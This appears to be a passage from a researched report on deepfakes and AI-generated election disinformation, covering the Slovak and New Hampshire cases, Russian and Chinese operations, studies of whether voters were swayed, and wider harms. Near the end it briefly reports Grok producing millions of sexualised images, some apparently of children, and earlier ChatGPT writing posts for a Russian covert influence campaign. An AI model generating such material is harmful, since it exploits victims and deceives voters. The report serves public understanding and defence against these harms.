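| 3 November | A former official describing a plot to rig Arizona's vote | Fake interview with an AI-generated voice | 4 November |

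There is good evidence that the videos were staged. Local officials said the envelopes and ballots in the Pennsylvania video were not the kind the county used (Michigan Public, 2024). Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, found no sign of AI in the Georgia video and called it "simply staged". He noticed that the speaker's eyes moved back and forth as though he were reading a script (Tuquero, 2024).

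Thompson (2024), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Actual Insider Saying Arizona Plans To Rig*, again reports that detection tools found AI-generated audio in the Arizona interview. Such tools make mistakes, but a human analyst at the detection service confirmed the finding, and Logically Facts, a second fact-checking organisation, reached the same conclusion in *Video of alleged Arizona election insider is Russian-linked fake*. Storm-1516 had used the technique before. US intelligence had already found a synthetic voice in another video that Microsoft linked to the group, according to a 2024 news report in the AI Incident Database.

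Smith was right that the pace would pick up. The Arizona video came out two days before the vote. On the evening of Election Day, the FBI warned of three more fakes that used its name (Bond, 2024, *FBI warns fake videos impersonating the bureau are pushing false election claims*). According to PolitiFact's *This video about ballot fraud is not from the FBI*, the BBC had found more than 300 similar videos since the start of the year, made to look as if they came from government agencies or news organisations, and a Finnish analytics company linked them to Russia.

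But the largest known audiences came before the last days. The August assault video had at least five million impressions. The Pennsylvania and Georgia videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. Faster rebuttals may have kept the later audiences smaller, since the agencies attributed three of the four videos within about a day.

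None of the four faked a candidate's words, as the Slovak recording had. Russian groups could make that kind of fake too. Smith told the senators that one had posted an AI-enhanced video that morning, attributing to Harris words she never spoke at a rally. Linvill told Tuquero, though, that by the final days Russia was working to cast doubt on the count in case Trump lost. Trump's win made the effort "ultimately moot".

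### Taiwan and Romania

Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024 came closer to what people had feared. On election day, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-1376 posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had dropped out of the race in November and had made no such endorsement. Microsoft judged that AI had probably generated his voice, and said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated days before, so the audio repeated an existing false claim. YouTube removed the recordings, probably before they reached many people.

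Romania is a much weaker example, although its Constitutional Court took the most drastic step of the year. On 6 December 2024 it annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won. The ruling mentioned the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign, but did not identify a deepfake or explain what AI had done. The intelligence files the government declassified two days earlier were mainly about coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and cyberattacks. They compared the methods to Russian operations elsewhere, without publishing proof that Russia had directed this one. As far as anyone has shown, the operation worked mainly by spreading content widely, and AI's role in it remains unknown.

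### State use of AI since 2024

States have used AI far more since then. In July 2025, Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than double the number from July 2024 and over ten times the number from 2023, according to AP (2025). That suggests roughly a hundred or fewer in July 2024, during the American campaign. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes new "AI-first actors" that try to flood people with synthetic material instead of producing a single spectacular fake. The counts cover only samples that Microsoft's analysts found and assessed, so better detection would also raise them. There is no matching count of fakes made without AI.

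Bloomberg traced more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023 to Storm-1516, and found that the network was producing them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before, according to Meduza. The network now uses AI to process its audio and video, and Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the tools.

The network still puts a lot of effort into distribution. The X account that has published the most of its fakes, almost 60, has more than 630,000 followers. In the network's operations around Armenia's 2026 election, the most active account posted in 26 campaigns, and 93.9% of its posts that year were retweets, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). It averaged over 325 posts a day, which suggests automation, but automated retweeting doesn't need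 generative AI.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to promote a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. The chatbot wrote social media posts, most of which few people saw, and made logos for Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators mostly copied the institute's supposed research, as DCWeekly had done with its articles before it adopted AI. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

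## Did deepfakes sway voters, and what other harm did they do?

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election in 2023 or 2024, but hardly anyone was in a position to measure such an effect. The cases people cite most often are a fake recording in Slovakia and a fake phone call from President Biden in New Hampshire. Enough is known about both to put rough limits on the effect they could have had.

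### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a video appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The video showed a still image, and the sound was poor enough to need subtitles.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the deepfake's spread through 28 September. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account whose owner remains unknown. Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views. The police issued a warning within an hour or so, and a fact-checker at the AFP news agency published a rebuttal shortly before 10 p.m. The fact-checker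 put the total at more than 100,000 views.

The rebuttal took only ten hours, but it came during the pre-election "silence period", when Slovak media are not allowed to discuss the campaign. Marček still had the video on his profile in November.

Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Fico's party, Smer, finished about 148,000 votes ahead. If the fake kept Šimečka's supporters at home or brought out extra voters for Fico, it would have needed to affect about 148,000 people to change the result, which is probably more than the number who saw it on the platforms where anyone counted views. If it made people switch from Šimečka's party to Smer, about 74,000 switches would have been enough, because each would have moved the margin by two votes. That is still well over half of the known views, and many of those viewers were presumably Fico supporters already.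 A decisive effect is therefore unlikely, but it can't be ruled out, because the video also spread by chain email and in private chats, where nobody could count views.

Much of the speculation about a stolen victory began with exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. These polls are poor evidence because they ask people how they have just voted, so they should already have included any votes the fake had changed two days earlier. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters. They also report that only 18% of Slovaks trusted the government, more than half believed stories about election manipulation, and many felt a long-standing attachment to Russia. Such a public is receptive to a fake about vote-rigging, but may have voted for Fico without it.

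*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues the opposite, that the recording played a key role by galvanising disenchanted voters. The paper describes its analysis as speculative because it lacked data.

### New Hampshire, January 2024

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, phone calls in a cloned Biden voice told likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording. A broadcasting company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator.

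Kramer had made the calls appear to come from the phone of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. He chose the number to make the message believable, but that choice also helped expose him. Someone had called the number back by 6:17 p.m., and ten more people had called by about 8 p.m. The former chair reported the hoax to the state attorney general the next morning, when journalists were already covering it.

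Biden wasn't on the ballot, because his party had not sanctioned the primary, but he won as a write-in candidate with 63.8% of the vote, nearly 55,000 votes ahead of Dean Phillips. Even if every call had kept one Biden voter at home, he would have lost less than a fifth of that lead.

The call may still have kept some people at home. This is one of the few cases where researchers could find out, because the dialling company had a list of the numbers and American states record who votes. They could compare turnout among the people Kramer targeted with turnout among similar Democrats he didn't, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

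The legal outcomes were mixed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, doubled. The fine was for the false caller ID, which would also have been illegal with a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because it was unsanctioned, and that he meant the call as a warning about AI. That November, after he failed to appear in a civil case, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. He said he would not pay the voters, and he has refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

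### Why researchers found so little effect

Sam Stockwell of CETaS told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated disinformation had "meaningfully impacted" election results across 2024. The two main reasons he gives in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* are that there was little such disinformation compared with other falsehoods, and that the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

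The second reason fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account of demand. People look for claims that suit their worldview and are less sceptical of them. More fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, and a crude edit satisfies them about as well as a polished deepfake. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to close, polarised races in which both sides already reach voters well. That excludes elections like Bangladesh's in 2024, which the main opposition boycotted.

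Even well-funded campaigns find it hard to persuade voters. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. A deepfake that people see once, from an account they may not trust, has far less chance of persuading them. Simon and Altay think politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more in 2024 than AI did.

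This is a persuasive explanation of why most fakes do nothing, but less so for a rare, well-timed one. Campaign ads mostly repeat what voters have already heard, while a fabricated scandal gives them something new, and Simon and Altay accept that people adjust their beliefs a little when they learn something new. Reaching people who already agree can also matter if it gets them to vote, and the experiment with 754 ads found small effects on turnout.

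Politicians' lies and deepfakes can also overlap. In Slovakia, the deepfake's known audience came largely through two prominent politicians, one of whom told Kőváry Sólymos that he chose what he liked from about 300 messages and posted it. De Nadal and Jančárik worry about politicians who pass off deepfakes as genuine and then claim to have believed them.

### What a missing effect can prove

A fake that lowered a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point could decide a close election, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would miss the change because its margin of error is about three points in either direction. Polling more people would reduce the error, but it wouldn't separate the fake's effect from that of other news in the same week.

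To isolate the fake's effect, researchers would need to know who saw it and how similar people who didn't see it voted. The advertising experiments could detect very small effects because researchers chose at random who would see the ads. It would be unethical to do that with a fabricated scandal in a real election.

Researchers usually don't know who saw a deepfake. In Slovakia, Kőváry Sólymos used a Facebook search tool that covered public pages, public groups and verified profiles. It found only 20 posts about the fake, which had spread mainly through personal accounts. In UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), Stockwell called for better access to platforms' data. *Disinformation*, a research summary from the British security research centre CREST, describes Americans' direct exposure to influence operations as tiny, but operations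 in conflict settings as almost completely unstudied.

The 2024 record is therefore good evidence against large effects, because a fake that shifted a race by ten points would have shown up in polls and results. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, particularly in local races, where Stockwell expects voters to be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers to be watching.

### Deception and persuasion in experiments

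Experiments can supply the missing comparison group, though in artificial conditions. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with fabricated scandals about politicians in video, audio or text. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake videos credible, but they found the same falsehoods about as credible in audio or text. Today's generators make better videos than the ones tested, so the result may not hold for current deepfakes.

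Chatbots have produced much larger effects, but they persuade by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. It seemed to win by supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A deepfake lacks this advantage because it can't answer objections or offer more facts.

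The evidence on how chatbots compare with ordinary campaigning has also changed. In July 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Eight months later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In another set of trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

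Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments of this kind make people pay attention. Outside an experiment, voters can close the chat window. In the earlier studies that Simon and Altay reviewed, researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, and it was unclear whether anyone would engage with them in the same way in everyday life.

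None of this supports the claim about deepfakes, because Smith was warning about deceptive content, and a chatbot can change someone's mind without faking anything. Still, it means we can infer little about AI's power to persuade in later elections from the weak record of deepfakes in 2024.

### Did precautions prevent the harm?

A warning can look mistaken if people act on it and prevent the harm. Platforms, governments and fact-checkers spent much of 2024 preparing for deepfakes, and Meta's refusal of 590,000 requests to generate images of American candidates suggests that the precautions had some effect.

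The early cases offer limited support for this view. Fact-checkers and police exposed the Slovak fake, and the misused phone number helped expose the New Hampshire one. Neither exposure required a watermark, and both came before the technology companies signed their accord in February 2024. Tighter controls might have prevented the Biden call, since the magician used a commercial voice generator from ElevenLabs. But Kramer could have hired an impersonator, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, and existing rules against deceptive robocalls already applied. The FCC quickly clarified those rules, confirming on 8 February that restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones.

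It is harder to tell whether the companies kept their promises, because none of the accord's eight commitments provided for an outside audit and their loose wording makes failure difficult to prove. Meta's figure shows that one company enforced one policy, at least in the cases it counted, but not how many requests got through.

An experiment with more than 1,500 Americans also casts some doubt on the labels that Smith wanted. Policy messages shifted opinion by almost ten points whether the label credited AI or a human expert, Hedrih (2026) reported in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. Most participants believed the labels. But these messages were arguments about policy, which can be right even if AI wrote them. A label on a supposed recording of a candidate could well have more effect, because viewers would learn that the event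 may never have happened.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking what people did after a company refused their request. The safeguard prevented something if they gave up, but not if they made an equally effective fake another way. Researchers could also compare similar elections with strong and weak protections, or platforms that introduced labels at different times. If the fakes that got past the protections prove as harmless as the rest, the threat was probably overrated.

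The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, but later elections don't provide a clear test of whether precautions worked, because AI tools improved at the same time. Bangladesh had many more AI fakes in 2026 than in 2024, but the 2026 election, unlike the one in 2024, was also a real contest, which could help explain the increase. Precautions probably reduced the number of fakes in 2024. There is much less reason to think they stopped fakes from changing a result, because the fakes that did circulate seem to have achieved little.

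### Harms that do not depend on the result

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit airport. Anyone could check the claim, because thousands of people had been there. A recording of a private conversation would be much harder to authenticate.

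In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal misinformation. The politicians regained some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but the excuse largely failed when there was video. Better deepfakes could make the excuse more effective by reducing people's trust in video, even if nobody uses a deepfake against the politician concerned.

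Doubt can hurt honest people too. During Britain's 2024 election, internet users decided a real candidate was AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such rumours, and also found voters who were unsure whether election material was authentic. Warnings can also do damage when governments act on them. De Nadal and Jančárik point to laws against misinformation, including in Germany and Hungary, that have weakened protections for independent journalism.

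Sexual deepfakes can cause harm without fooling anyone. Several British women in politics told journalists in 2024 that fake pornography of them had distressed them, and Stockwell fears that more cases could deter women from standing. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported more than 35,000 mentions (not separate images) on deepfake websites of such material depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The problem extends far beyond politics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

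Fraud also has to deceive far fewer people than an election hoax does. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and transferred about $25 million. The criminals had to deceive one person for long enough to move the money. A fake in Slovakia would have had to change tens of thousands of votes in two days to swing the election, and the police warned people about it on the first afternoon.
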